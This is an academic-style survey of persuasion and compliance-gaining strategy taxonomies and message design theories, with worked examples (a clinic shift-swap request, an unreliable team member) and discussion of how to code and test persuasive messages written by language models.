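# Persuasion strategy taxonomies and their use in assessing messages written by language models

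## What a persuasion strategy is and what can be tested about it

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does by communicating with them. A persuasion strategy is a recognisable way of doing this, such as offering a reward, citing evidence, or praising someone just before asking for something. Over some sixty years, communication researchers have sorted these strategies into taxonomies, which are sets of named and defined categories, and have built theories about why people choose one strategy over another. More recently, researchers have applied the same taxonomies to messages written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out how the models persuade and whether they do it well.

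Judging whether a language model uses persuasion strategies well means asking whether its message contains a strategy, whether that strategy suits the reader, and whether the message has any effect on the reader. The answers can differ for the same message, but it is easy to mistake evidence about one question for evidence about another.

### Persuasion and compliance gaining

Scholars disagree about whether persuasion has to succeed. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe starts from clear cases, which nearly everybody would call persuasion, and Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* describes five features that these cases share. The persuader intends to influence someone, the attempt succeeds, the other person has some freedom to refuse, the influence works through communication, and it changes a mental state, even if the final aim is an act. In Worthington's examples, talking a roommate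 into lending a textbook is persuasion, but taking it without asking is not. Threatening to evict a roommate who won't lend it is a borderline case, because it is unclear how free the roommate was.

O'Keefe defines persuasion as requiring success, so "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense. Other scholars require only an attempt. Kline's *Persuasion* presents O'Keefe's definition alongside Richard Perloff's, in which communicators "try to convince other people to change their own attitudes or ...". A textbook chapter also titled *Persuasion* counts failed attempts as persuasion because the intention was there.

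Persuasion is much easier to test if its definition includes failed attempts. If the definition required success, nobody could say whether a message was persuasion until its reader had reacted, and a strategy that never worked would not count as a persuasion strategy. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as "an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs, or behaviour" and then look for evidence of success in people's responses. When a model writes the text, the intention can be the researchers', since the studies in the survey all involve researchers who want readers persuaded and use a model to write the messages.

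*What You Need to Know About: Compliance Gaining strategies* (BINUS, 2016) describes compliance gaining as the part of persuasion that aims at behaviour rather than attitudes, where one person wants a particular other person to do a particular thing. A colleague who agrees to work on Saturday has complied, but may still think the rota is unfair. Another colleague may come to believe that everyone should take a turn at weekends but not comply, because they still never work one.

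Many of the best-known lists of strategies come from research on compliance gaining, while much of the work on language models measures political opinions. A list made for requesting favours may lack categories that matter in an argument about immigration policy. It may also include threats, which are at the edge of persuasion or outside it under O'Keefe's condition about freedom.

### Language models and prompts

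A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. According to *Generative AI Models* (2024), it uses probabilities learned from very large collections of text to predict the next character, word or sequence of words. Developers usually train it in two phases, first on general text and then on material for a particular task.

Because the output depends on probabilities, the same prompt can produce a different message each time, so a single message is weak evidence of what a model tends to write. If the prompt is "Write to a colleague and ask for a shift swap", the model chooses the strategy. If the prompt adds "and offer something in return", an offer in the message shows that the model can follow an instruction, but not whether it would make offers without being told to.

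### Presence, fit and effect

Suppose that somebody who works at a clinic wants a Saturday off and writes this to a colleague:

> (1) You handled the Christmas rota better than anyone.
> (2) I know weekends are hard for you with the children.
> (3) Could you possibly take my Saturday shift?
> (4) I would cover two of yours in January.
> (5) If nobody takes it, the clinic closes and thirty patients lose their appointments.

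This message is invented and reappears in later sections. The writer praises the colleague in sentence 1 and acknowledges the burden of the favour in sentence 2. The request comes only in sentence 3, softened by "could you possibly". The writer then offers a trade, and finally describes what will happen to other people if nobody agrees.

Presence is whether a strategy appears in a message. Sentence 4, for example, uses the strategy of offering something in return. A coder (a person or model that assigns a taxonomy's categories to text) can establish this from the words and the category's definition alone.

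Fit is whether the strategy suits the goal and the reader, which can't be judged from the text alone. Two January shifts are a generous offer for one Saturday, provided that the colleague will be working at the clinic in January. The idea goes back to Aristotle, whose rhetoric, in the account Kline quotes, is the ability to see "what is possibly persuasive in every given case". Fit also depends on which goals count. Wilson's *Coordinating compliance and face goals within persuasive messages* examines how people who seek compliance also pursue other goals, such as making a good impression and protecting (or sometimes attacking) the other person's identity and autonomy. Sentence 5 might get the shift covered but damage the relationship, since it makes the colleague answerable for thirty patients. Whether it fits therefore depends partly on how much the writer cares about getting on with the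 colleague afterwards.

An assessor must be able to judge fit before the reply arrives. If "it fitted" only meant "it worked", the term would be redundant. This probably makes fit the hardest of the three to measure, because the assessor has nothing to count and no outcome to record, and must rely on reasons that well-informed people may weigh differently.

Effect is whether the strategy moves the reader, and testing it requires a comparison. If the colleague says yes, they may have needed the extra pay and would have agreed to sentence 3 on its own, in which case the offer in sentence 4 only committed the writer to two shifts in January. One colleague's answer can't show whether the offer made a difference. A test could instead divide several hundred colleagues at random, sending all five sentences to one half and leaving out sentence 4 for the other. If 40 in 100 agree when the offer is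 included, that figure alone is no evidence of the offer's effect. If 34 in 100 agree without the offer, the best estimate of its effect is 6 percentage points (these figures are also invented).

The comparison also needs a definite outcome, such as whether the recipient says yes, turns up on Saturday, or thinks better of the writer. Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes like these from proxies, such as how persuasive people judge a message to be. The two can differ, since a recipient who finds the message very convincing may still stay at home.

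A message can pass any one of the three tests and fail the other two. The table below again uses the strategy of offering something in return.

| What the writer sends, and to whom | Is an offer present? | Does the message fit? | Does it change what the colleague does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sentences, to a colleague who leaves the clinic for good on 31 December | Yes | No: shifts in January are worth nothing to someone who has left | No: the colleague declines |
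| Sentence 3 alone, to a close friend who has swapped shifts with the writer for years | No | Yes: a plain question is normal between them, and an offer might seem cold | No: the friend has a wedding that day |
| "Take my Saturday", to a colleague who hates orders but is short of money | No | No: the wording is rude and gives no reason | Yes: the colleague had not known that the shift was free |

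The rude message is the most likely to mislead. It moved the colleague because it said a paid shift was available, which almost any wording would have conveyed, but someone who saw only the outcome might conclude that blunt orders work. The plain question to a friend could be misjudged in a different way. The friend would much rather receive it than the five-sentence message, but a coder who counted strategies and assumed that more were better would rank it well below.

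### Keeping the effect out of the definition

The names of some strategies can refer either to what a message contains or to its effect on the reader. "Fear appeal", for example, can mean a message that describes a danger or one that frightens its reader. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that researchers should define the features of a message by its content rather than by the reader's reaction.

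O'Keefe argues this from the writer's point of view. Suppose experiments show that strong fear appeals are persuasive, where a strong fear appeal is defined as one that arouses a lot of fear. The writer then knows that frightening people would help, but not which words would frighten them. O'Keefe finds the same problem in research on argument quality. The elaboration likelihood model, a prominent theory, holds that argument strength matters most when readers think hard about a message. But its researchers identify strong arguments by telling people to think about them and checking whether the resulting thoughts are mostly favourable. It is therefore not very surprising if strong arguments persuade careful readers, and a writer still doesn't know what makes an argument strong.

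O'Keefe's simplest example is length. If a researcher writes a long and a short version of a message and readers notice no difference, the versions still differ in length. Whether a message contains a metaphor, or an offer to work two shifts in January, also doesn't depend on what readers notice.

Readers' reactions are still worth collecting as evidence about what happens between the message and the outcome. Sentence 5 may make the colleague feel guilty, and the guilt may lead the colleague to agree. A researcher would need evidence for each step to show this, and O'Keefe points out that studies of guilt appeals have commonly left one out. They reported that the message made people feel guilty and whether it persuaded them, but not whether the people who felt guiltier were the ones who changed their minds, even though the data needed to check this were often available.

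By this argument, a category such as "describes harm to other people if the reader refuses" suits sentence 5 better than one such as "makes the reader feel guilty", because a coder can find a description of harm in the text, but only the colleague could report any guilt.

O'Keefe concedes that the line between a message and its reader's response is not really this clean, and gives meaning as the obvious difficulty. Sentence 1, "You handled the Christmas rota better than anyone", is praise if the rota went well and sarcasm if half the staff ended up working on Christmas Day by mistake. So deciding whether a strategy is present also takes some interpretation, and two sensible coders may disagree. They still cannot settle it by looking at the reply, because a colleague saying no does not turn praise into an insult.

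### Why the testing matters now

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), said only that content from AI systems can be as effective as content from people in experiments. Later that year Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that models were more persuasive than trained persuaders in text conversation, but that result alone does not identify which strategies were responsible. A model's messages differ from a person's in length, speed and content, among other things, and any of these might account for the gap. Participants' ratings do not settle the question either, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues caution, they capture how people perceived their partner, and someone who was convinced may simply rate everything highly. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade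 professionals in lab settings*, thinks that the advantage probably does not hold outside the laboratory, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of it there so far. Knowing which strategies matter would help with that question, because a strategy that needs fifteen minutes of someone's full attention is unlikely to do much in an advertisement. It would also help people decide how to respond to persuasive models. If the advantage came from flattery, developers could try to train it out and readers could learn to watch for it, but neither would help much if it came from the amount that a model can write.

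## Lists of strategies for gaining compliance

Researchers need names for strategies before they can find out which ones make a message persuasive. Much of the research on compliance gaining is based on, or critical of, a list that two sociologists published in the 1960s. Marwell and Schmitt (1967) drew up a preliminary list in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* as part of a general model of how people get others to do things. In a second paper that year, they asked students how likely they would be to use each of 16 strategies.

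### The 16 strategies

The list is deductive, meaning its writers worked from theory instead of collecting messages. According to *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025), the theory was French and Raven's account of social power. French and Raven traced one person's power over another to rewards, punishments, expertise, formal position, and being someone others want to resemble.

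The students' questionnaire described four situations, including one in which a father wants his son to do his homework. It offered one message per strategy in each situation, 64 in all, and 608 undergraduates rated how likely they would be to use each message. *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* (Boster, 1977) reanalysed their answers. The table gives its average ratings, where 1 means "definitely would use" and 6 means "definitely would not use". The examples in the table are invented, and each involves a parent who wants a teenager to study.

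| Strategy | What the persuader does or claims | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive expertise | Complying will pay off in the natural course of things | "With good grades you can pick your college." | 2.40 |
| Liking | Is friendly and helpful first, to put the other person in a good mood | Chats about last night's match, then mentions homework | 2.91 |
| Negative expertise | Refusing will cost the other person in the natural course of things | "Without maths, half the courses are closed to you." | 3.35 |
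| Positive altercasting | A person with good qualities would comply | "Someone as grown-up as you would start tonight." | 3.38 |
| Positive self-feeling | The other person will feel better about themselves | "You'll be proud of yourself afterwards." | 3.80 |
| Positive esteem | People they value will think better of them | "Your grandmother will be so impressed." | 3.99 |
| Pre-giving | Gives a reward before asking | "Here's the guitar you wanted. Now, about your homework..." | 4.01 |
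| Promise | Will reward compliance | "Study all week and I'll pay for the concert." | 4.10 |
| Altruism | Needs the favour badly | "Please, do it for my sake." | 4.48 |
| Moral appeal | Refusing is immoral | "It's wrong to waste an education." | 4.61 |
| Negative self-feeling | The other person will feel worse about themselves | "You'll be ashamed if you fail." | 4.68 |
| Debt | The other person owes it for past favours | "After all the lifts I've given you, you owe me this." | 4.77 |
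| Negative esteem | People they value will think worse of them | "Your grandmother will be so disappointed." | 4.95 |
| Negative altercasting | Only a person with bad qualities would refuse | "Only a baby would leave it this late." | 4.98 |
| Aversive stimulation | Keeps punishing until the other person complies | "I'm keeping your phone until you start." | 5.08 |
| Threat | Will punish refusal | "Fail this test and you lose your phone." | 5.14 |

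Only the top four strategies fall on the "would use" side of the scale, whose midpoint is 3.5. Eight strategies form pairs, such as positive and negative esteem, and the students preferred the positive version in every pair. The students reported only what they thought they would do, and no teenager received any of the messages, so the ratings are not evidence that talking about college works better than taking away a phone.

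The students' willingness also depended on the situation. Boster added up each student's ratings across the 16 strategies, reversing them so that a higher total meant more willingness. On a scale of 0 to 80, the average was about 33 in the two situations where the persuader could believe that compliance was for the other person's good, and about 26 in the two where only the persuader stood to gain. Boster suggests that people allow themselves harsher methods when they think they are helping. This is plausible, but Boster came up with the explanation to fit the averages, and four situations are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

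### Do the strategies form larger groups?

Marwell and Schmitt also used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of answers that tend to rise and fall together, to look for groups among the 16 strategies. They reported five factors: rewarding activity, punishing activity, expertise, activation of impersonal commitments, and activation of personal commitments.

One of Boster's two objections to this is that the analysis describes differences between the students and can't establish which strategies are alike in meaning. For example, whether a promise is a kind of reward depends on how someone defines the two terms, so a survey can't settle it.

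The other objection is that the five factors may be a by-product of the method. Boster proposes that persuaders differ in only one respect, their "ethical threshold", which is how unpleasant a message has to be before they refuse to use it. Let A be the emotional impact that the persuader expects a message to have, with higher numbers for more pleasant messages, and let T be the persuader's threshold. Then:

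probability of using the message = Φ(A − T)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The probability is 50% when the impact equals the threshold, and approaches 0% or 100% as the two move apart. It is rarely exactly 0% or 100% because messages are ambiguous and persuaders are unsure how the listener will react.

For a pleasant message (A = 2), the formula gives probabilities of 84% for a scrupulous persuader (T = 1), 98% for an average one (T = 0) and 99.9% for a ruthless one (T = −1). For a nasty message (A = −2), the probabilities are 0.1%, 2% and 16%. So answers about pleasant messages mainly identify the scrupulous people, and answers about nasty messages mainly identify the ruthless ones. Answers about pleasant messages will therefore correlate well with one another and less well with answers about nasty ones, and a factor analysis will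 produce separate groups even though the people differ on a single scale.

The students' data fit this quite well. Strategies with similar average ratings correlated most strongly, and the correlations mostly shrank as the difference in ratings grew. But researchers analysed such data in different ways. *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* explains that some treated each message separately, some grouped the messages by factor analysis, and others added everything into one score. Two studies using the same checklist could therefore be measuring different things.

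### Lists that start from messages, trades or older lists

An inductive list starts from what people write or do. In *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981), Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin derived their strategies from messages that people had composed for persuasive situations, and argued that this made the classification more valid and reliable. Multidimensional scaling produces a map in which strategies that people judge to be similar lie close together. A researcher can use the map to check whether people who didn't invent the categories see the strategies as distinct, and to find which properties separate them.

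An inductive list includes things that people do but theorists overlook. For example, the 16 strategies have no category for simply asking, although many requests contain nothing else. But an inductive list depends on who wrote the messages and what they were asked to achieve, so a list based on students' messages to their friends could easily miss strategies that debt collectors use.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini instead studied people who persuade for a living, by joining in the work of marketers, fundraisers and salespeople. The reasoning was evolutionary. Salespeople teach successful methods to their trainees, and those with unsuccessful methods change them or go out of business, so the methods that remain should be effective ones. Cialdini's six principles, as Muir and colleagues summarise them, are:

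- **Reciprocity:** people feel that they must repay a debt.
- **Commitment and consistency:** people feel that they must honour what they have agreed to or said they support.
- **Scarcity:** an offer is rare or will soon end.
- **Liking:** people follow those whom they like or resemble.
- **Authority:** people follow authority figures.
- **Social proof:** people follow social norms.

Cialdini's method, unlike a student's rating, gives some reason to expect these principles to work. The evidence is weaker for any one principle, because a sales routine has many parts and a useless part can remain alongside the effective ones.

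Aristotle's list is even shorter, with only ethos (the speaker's character), pathos (emotion), and logos (reason and evidence). These categories are so broad that few messages would fall outside them, but "uses pathos" could describe either a joke or a threat.

Muir and colleagues combined the deductive and inductive approaches. They screened 2,129 records, took strategies from 34 articles, and kept the strategies that appeared in several kinds of conversation, from family discussions to online grooming. Their taxonomy has seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof, and pressure. The strategies include 42 narrower "techniques", such as giving compliments or exchanging favours.

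They then asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone using the techniques on them. The participants rated 40 of the techniques (people in a pilot study had not understood the other two) on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. Presenting logical reasons had the lowest average rating, 1.92, and threats had the highest, 6.60. The participants also rated how harmful each technique was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

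Muir and colleagues grouped the ratings statistically and found two clusters rather than three. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to a "persuasion" cluster and 12 to a "manipulative-coercion" cluster, while the other ten, including promising rewards and exchanging favours, fit either. Participants thought that friendliness and humour hid the speaker's intentions best and that threats hid them least, although many scholars treat hidden intent as the mark of manipulation. A reader who looks only for pressure could therefore miss friendly or humorous attempts at influence.

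The wording of the task may have affected these judgements. The instructions' examples of what the speaker might want included money, free work and help with stealing from an employer. Someone who pictured a theft would probably find "remind of commitments" more sinister than someone who pictured free work. The participants estimated how well each technique would work on them, but nobody tried the techniques, so the study provides no evidence of how effective they are.

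### Kellermann and Cole's critique

By the 1990s researchers had produced so many lists that the lists themselves became a subject of study. Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64, according to *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, a Changing Minds web guide to their 1994 article. In the article, subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion", they complain that the categories overlap, mix the form of a message with its content, and follow no ordering principle, as the 16 strategies illustrate.

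Boster had already noticed that positive esteem and positive expertise overlap. A father who tells his son that his friends would be proud of him for doing well in maths is using positive esteem. But the friends' pride is also a good consequence of studying, so a coder could just as well choose positive expertise.

Some categories are defined by what the persuader says and others by when the persuader acts, so form and content get mixed up. A promise and pre-giving can involve the same guitar and differ only in whether the teenager gets it before or after studying. Moral appeal depends only on content and can come at any point. A coder can therefore correctly assign a single message to two categories.

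Half of the 16 strategies follow a pattern, though their names don't make it obvious. Each involves a good or bad consequence from one of four sources: the persuader (promise and threat), the natural course of things (the two kinds of expertise), the other person's own conscience (self-feeling), or people that person values (esteem). The other eight, such as debt and liking, don't fit this pattern. Without a principle that covers all 16, nobody can tell whether the list is complete or whether a seventeenth strategy would be new.

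Recent work has the same problems. Muir and colleagues classify "emotional plea" as an appeal to emotion but "seek sympathy" as a form of pressure, and coders would probably struggle to separate the two reliably. Most of the participants' ratings also put "seek sympathy" in the persuasion cluster rather than under pressure.

Lists can still be useful despite this criticism. Boster notes that later researchers applied the 16 strategies to 11 new situations and could always write a suitable message for each strategy. Boster also examined a study by Miller, Boster, Roloff and Seibold, in which 168 people rated 64 new messages by how willing they were to use them. A message's strategy accounted for about 55% of the variation in its average rating, more than it would if the categories were meaningless.

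But the prediction fails for some categories. Boster converted the ratings in both studies to a scale from 0 to 100 (most willing), and threats averaged 17 in the 1967 study and 46 in the later one. Boster attributes the difference to the writers having thought of different threats, which can range from "I won't fix dinner tonight" to "I want a divorce". A coder who records only that a message contains a threat therefore loses most of what matters about it.

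Researchers can still use these lists to record which strategies are present in a message, provided that they say which list they used and write a rule for each overlap between strategies. The number of strategies in a message means little by itself, because researchers will usually find more in the same text with a list of 64 than with a list of six. It may often be better to record separately who would bring about a consequence, whether it is good or bad, and who would experience it, since the strategy names combine these features.

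### Choosing from a list and writing a message

Researchers also dispute what people's answers to a checklist measure. In *Item Desirability Effects in Compliance-Gaining Research*, Burleson, Wilson and colleagues (1988) distinguished between a "selection procedure", in which people rate ready-made strategies, and a "construction procedure", in which they write their own messages. Researchers had used selection much more often. Burleson and colleagues suspected that people rated strategies highly if they sounded nice, and called this the item desirability effect.

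Burleson and colleagues ran seven studies on the 16 strategies and on Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list. Ratings of how socially appropriate each strategy was accurately predicted how likely people said they were to use it. The likelihood ratings were also fairly unreliable. The construction procedure was much less open to social desirability bias, and Burleson and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the checklists. Researchers who take this advice need a way to code constructed messages, and Sorensen (1989), in *The Strategy Selection-construction Controversy*, offered a scheme for coding those that teachers construct.

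Franklin Boster, John Hunter and David Seibold each replied in the same journal. Boster and Seibold had co-written the earlier 168-person study, and Hunter had helped with the mathematics of Boster's model. Hunter's reply was titled *Failure of the Social Desirability Response Set Hypothesis*. A response set is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, in this case to look good. Burleson and Wilson answered with *On the Continued Undesirability of Item Desirability*, so the exchange did not end in agreement.

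Boster's threshold model predicts a match between how appropriate messages are and whether people say they would use them, even if everyone answers honestly, because people who care how a listener will feel really would avoid nasty messages. On that view, Burleson and colleagues had found the reason for people's choices and mistaken it for a bias. But the match would look the same if people just wanted to seem considerate, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

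Evidence about personality is also ambiguous. In a study of 138 people that Boster describes, those who scored higher for Machiavellianism, a measure of cynical and manipulative attitudes, were slightly more willing to use the strategies overall (a correlation of 0.18). They may be more ruthless, or they may care less about making a good impression on a questionnaire.

The comparison with written messages is more informative. If the checklist recorded real preferences, it should not be much more prone to this bias than the messages people write themselves, but Burleson and colleagues found that it was. This supports their position, although the writers in a construction study may also try to make a good impression, since a researcher will read their messages.

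A researcher who shows a language model the 16 strategies and asks which it would choose is using the selection procedure, and the answer is likely to have the same weakness. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, so a model will probably rank "positive expertise" above "threat" regardless of what it would write in an actual message. Its choice is evidence about which strategies it describes as acceptable.

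A better test than having the model choose strategies from a list is to give it a situation, ask it to write the message, and then code the strategies in the text. This task is more natural for a model than for a student, because people use models to write messages they will send, while the student's message is never sent. The researcher can also ask the model, in separate conversations, to choose from the list and to rate how appropriate each strategy is. If the ratings predict the model's choices but not the strategies in its messages, the researcher has learned very little from the checklist about how the model persuades.

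### Coding the request for a shift swap

The table matches each sentence of the message to the clinic colleague with the closest of the 16 strategies in the older list and the closest technique in the recent list from Muir and colleagues. It also gives that technique's average rating on a scale from 1 (persuasion) to 7 (coercion).

| Sentence | Closest of the 16 strategies | Closest of the 42 techniques | Average rating |
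|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Praise for the Christmas rota | Liking | Give compliments, praise or flattery | 3.64 |
| 2. "I know weekends are hard for you" | None | Elicit or express empathy | 3.53 |
| 3. The request | None | Ask for favors | 2.55 |
| 4. Two shifts in January | Promise | Exchange favors | 3.33 |
| 5. The clinic closes and patients lose appointments | Unclear | Present information or evidence, or elicit feelings of guilt | 2.24 or 4.49 |

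Sentence 1 could be positive altercasting if it added that someone so good with rotas would surely help, but it doesn't. Sentence 4 is a promise because the reward depends on the colleague agreeing. It would be debt if the writer had already covered the two shifts and now mentioned them. Sentence 2 makes the request more considerate without giving any reason to accept it, and none of the 16 strategies covers this kind of politeness.

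Sentence 5 is much harder to classify. It describes a bad consequence that follows naturally from refusal, which resembles negative expertise. But that strategy requires the consequence to fall on the person who refuses, and here it falls on thirty patients. Moral appeal is possible, since most people think it is wrong to let patients down, but that judgment is not in the sentence. Altruism is also close, but by definition it involves the persuader asking for their own sake. A coder who follows O'Keefe and goes by the content, not by any guilt it might cause, would rule out negative self-feeling.

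The coder's choice matters because the two techniques in the last row have very different ratings. Sentence 5 is among the clearest examples of persuasion if it is coded as information, but it belongs in the manipulative-coercion cluster if it is coded as an attempt to cause guilt. Recording the features avoids some of this problem, but the text doesn't show who would close the clinic. If the writer is the manager who makes that decision, the same words may also be a threat.

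## Theories of how a persuasive message is designed

Theories of message design try to explain why a writer combines, for example, praise, an apology and a promise in one message. A coder can identify all three without learning the reason. The theories start with the goals that a situation raises, which often conflict, and try to explain how a writer gets from those goals to particular words. Barbara O'Keefe's 1988 article *The Logic of Message Design* attributes differences between writers to their assumptions about what communication is for. (She is not Daniel O'Keefe, who argued for defining messages by their content.) James Dillard's goals-plans-action theory describes the steps a person takes in deciding whether to make a request and how to word it.

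### Three assumptions about communication

Barbara O'Keefe called a person's working assumption about what communication is for a "message design logic", and distinguished expressive, conventional and rhetorical logics. The table gives her premise for each, as quoted in *The Message Design Logics of Responses to HIV Disclosures* (Caughlin, Brashers and colleagues, 2008).

| Logic | Premise | Typical content | What holds the message together |
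|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | "language is a medium for expressing thoughts and feelings" | Reactions to what has just happened, complaints, sometimes insults or threats that the reader can do nothing to avoid | Each part came into the writer's mind in response to events |
| Conventional | "communication is a game played cooperatively, according to socially conventional rules and procedures" | Requests, reasons, reminders of duties, apologies, polite wording | Each part supports one recognisable act, such as a request |
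| Rhetorical | "communication is the creation and negotiation of social selves and situations" | A new description of the situation or of people's roles in it, and plans for joint action | Each part serves an outcome that the writer wants both people to accept |

Someone with the expressive logic thinks a good message is clear and honest, and that if honesty would cause trouble, the only remedy is to leave something out. Someone with the conventional logic looks for the appropriate thing to say given each person's rights and duties, which they treat as fixed. Someone with the rhetorical logic treats those rights and duties as open to discussion, so the conversation can change what kind of situation the two people are in.

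Barbara O'Keefe ranked the logics as stages of development, with the rhetorical logic highest. She reasoned that people must be able to express a thought before they can follow conventions, and must know the conventions before they can renegotiate them. But she expected the higher logics to produce better messages only in complex situations, where goals compete. In a simple situation, such as asking for the salt, almost everyone speaks in the same way, and more sophistication would not help.

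### The unreliable team member

Her best-known test is a group-project problem for students. Ng (2017), in *Intercultural Communication in the Hospitality and Tourism Industry*, gave workers a version set in an office. The participant leads a team whose results will affect the participant's next pay rise. A team member called Ron comes late to meetings and has skipped one without warning. He has since apologised, mentioned family problems, and volunteered to do the background work for an important part of the project. The project is due next week, and the team plans to assemble the report tomorrow. Ron now says he hasn't finished and needs more time. The participant writes exactly what they would say to him.

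The leader needs the work, but also needs Ron to go on cooperating, and his family problems may be real. Ng's questionnaire included example replies of each kind:

- **Expressive:** The leader calls Ron lazy and claims to have known that he wouldn't do it. This may be sincere, but nothing in it gets the work done.
- **Conventional:** The leader reminds Ron that he volunteered and that the deadline was his responsibility, and asks him to finish as quickly as possible.
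- **Rhetorical:** The leader sympathises about his family, describes him as being as keen as everyone else to do well, suggests that a few hours' work would still help a lot, and invites him to call the others with questions.

In the rhetorical reply, the leader still asks Ron for the work but also treats him as a committed colleague who is having a bad month, a role he can accept by doing the work. Kind wording alone would not make a reply rhetorical. Under Ng's coding rules, a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" is conventional, and so is granting more time without offering help. Saying "we" doesn't count as rhetorical either if the leader dictates what happens next.

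### Choosing, separating or integrating goals

In 1987 Barbara O'Keefe and Gregory Shepherd described three ways to handle competing goals. A writer can choose one goal and drop the other, for example by demanding the work and ignoring Ron's feelings, or by telling him not to worry and giving up on the work. A writer can separate the goals by making the demand in one part of the message and softening it with an apology or an excuse in another. A writer can also integrate the goals by describing the situation so that they no longer conflict. The rhetorical reply does this by presenting finishing the work as a way for Ron to show his commitment.

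The rhetorical logic differs from goal integration because a rhetorical message can redefine a situation in pursuit of a single goal. Paulson (1990), in *The identification of differences in patterns of content and functional organization*, coded design logic and goal integration separately in messages from 235 students, who each responded to five complex situations. The results partly supported Barbara O'Keefe's claims about how the content and structure of messages differ between logics. But Paulson also found an unexpected negative relationship between a message's design logic and the number of goals it served. Assessors therefore can't assume that a message with a more sophisticated design serves more goals.

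### From goals to plans to words

Dillard's theory gives the competing goals different jobs. The influence goal, which Dillard also calls the primary goal, is the change that the writer wants in the other person. It gives the exchange its point: both people would say that the clinic message from the first section is about getting a Saturday off. Secondary goals come up in many situations and limit how the writer pursues the influence goal. Dillard lists five kinds, and the clinic worker could have all of them:

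- acting in line with their own principles, for example by not exaggerating the harm to patients
- keeping the exchange appropriate and smooth
- protecting the relationship with the colleague
- protecting their own time, money or safety, since two January shifts are a real cost
- managing their own feelings, such as nervousness about asking

The writer first weighs the influence goal against the secondary goals. If the influence goal is clearly stronger, the writer decides to ask and then looks for a plan, and if it is clearly weaker, the writer doesn't ask. If they are close, the writer looks for a plan before deciding, because a good enough plan might make asking acceptable.

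The writer first looks for a plan in memory, so someone who has swapped shifts before will probably reuse what worked. If no remembered plan meets both the influence goal and the secondary goals, the writer adapts one or makes up a new one. The more the influence goal matters, the more effort the writer puts into this. The writer then puts the plan into words, sees how the colleague reacts, and may change the plan or give up the goal.

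One consequence is that saying nothing also counts as a result. Some people who badly want a Saturday off will never send a message asking for it, so a collection of messages leaves them out. When a user prompts a language model to "Write to a colleague and ask for a shift swap", the user has already decided to ask. The model's message can show how it balances the goals, but not whether it would have asked at all.

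Researchers know less about why people adopt secondary goals. Wilson ran four experiments on this, some of which exposed people to material meant to bring certain goals to mind. Two did not support Wilson's predictions. In another, the exposure changed the goals people reported only when it was unclear why the other person had failed to meet an obligation, and only among people who think about others in relatively complex terms. Ron's case is similarly unclear, since he may be lazy or have a family crisis, so it probably shows larger differences between writers than a clearer case would.

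Barbara O'Keefe later objected to explanations in which a type of goal leads to a type of action. In *Managing the Flow of Ideas*, an unfinished manuscript, she and Bruce Lambert argue that a message is a collection of separate thoughts, each with its own effects (O'Keefe and Lambert, 1993). Lambert had analysed 320 messages to a friend who keeps cancelling dates, sorted their contents into 72 types of thought, and trained a small neural network to predict which types a writer would express from the thoughts the writer had ticked on a checklist. Very different thoughts, some nearly contradictory, made the same type of sentence more likely, so the sentence probably served different purposes for different writers.

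This is a problem for lists of strategies, which the manuscript criticises by name, and for her own earlier method of giving a whole message one label. In a study of 85 messages in which pharmacy students urged a patient to comply with treatment, only 3 of 11 content themes influenced how effective people thought the messages were. A single label for the whole message can't show which part had the effect.

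### Do readers prefer rhetorical messages?

Rhetorical messages mostly get better ratings than conventional or expressive ones. Caughlin and colleagues asked 548 students to imagine that a brother or sister had just told them about an HIV diagnosis, and to write a reply. The researchers coded 174 replies as expressive, 298 as conventional and 66 as rhetorical. They then picked ten of each kind at random, and 459 people living with HIV each rated one reply for how comforting and appropriate it was. Rhetorical replies got the highest ratings and expressive replies the lowest. Scott, Caughlin and colleagues (2013), in *Do Message Features Influence Responses to Depression Disclosure?*, found the same order when 352 people with depression rated replies written by students.

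These studies have good judges and real messages, but they are about comforting people, not influencing them. On influence, Caughlin and colleagues cite earlier work in which undergraduates rated rhetorical persuasive messages as the most effective and competent, and patients with high blood pressure preferred rhetorical messages about taking their medication. Ng asked 177 hospitality and tourism workers in Singapore and the United States to rate six replies to Ron. The table gives the average effectiveness ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

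| Reply to Ron | Logic | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls him lazy | Expressive | 2.32 | 2.19 |
| Accuses him of not caring and threatens a reprimand | Expressive | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Reminds him of his responsibility and asks for the work quickly | Conventional | 2.93 | 3.08 |
| Thanks him for volunteering and asks him to follow through | Conventional | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| Notes his interest and suggests one more day | Rhetorical | 3.49 | 3.26 |
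| Sympathises, expresses confidence and offers help | Rhetorical | 3.68 | 3.59 |

The averages favour the rhetorical logic, but the American workers rated the better conventional reply more effective than one of the rhetorical ones. The two conventional replies also differ from each other more than the better one differs from either rhetorical reply. Each logic is represented by only two replies, so details such as thanks, sympathy or an extra day might explain the ratings as well as the logic does.

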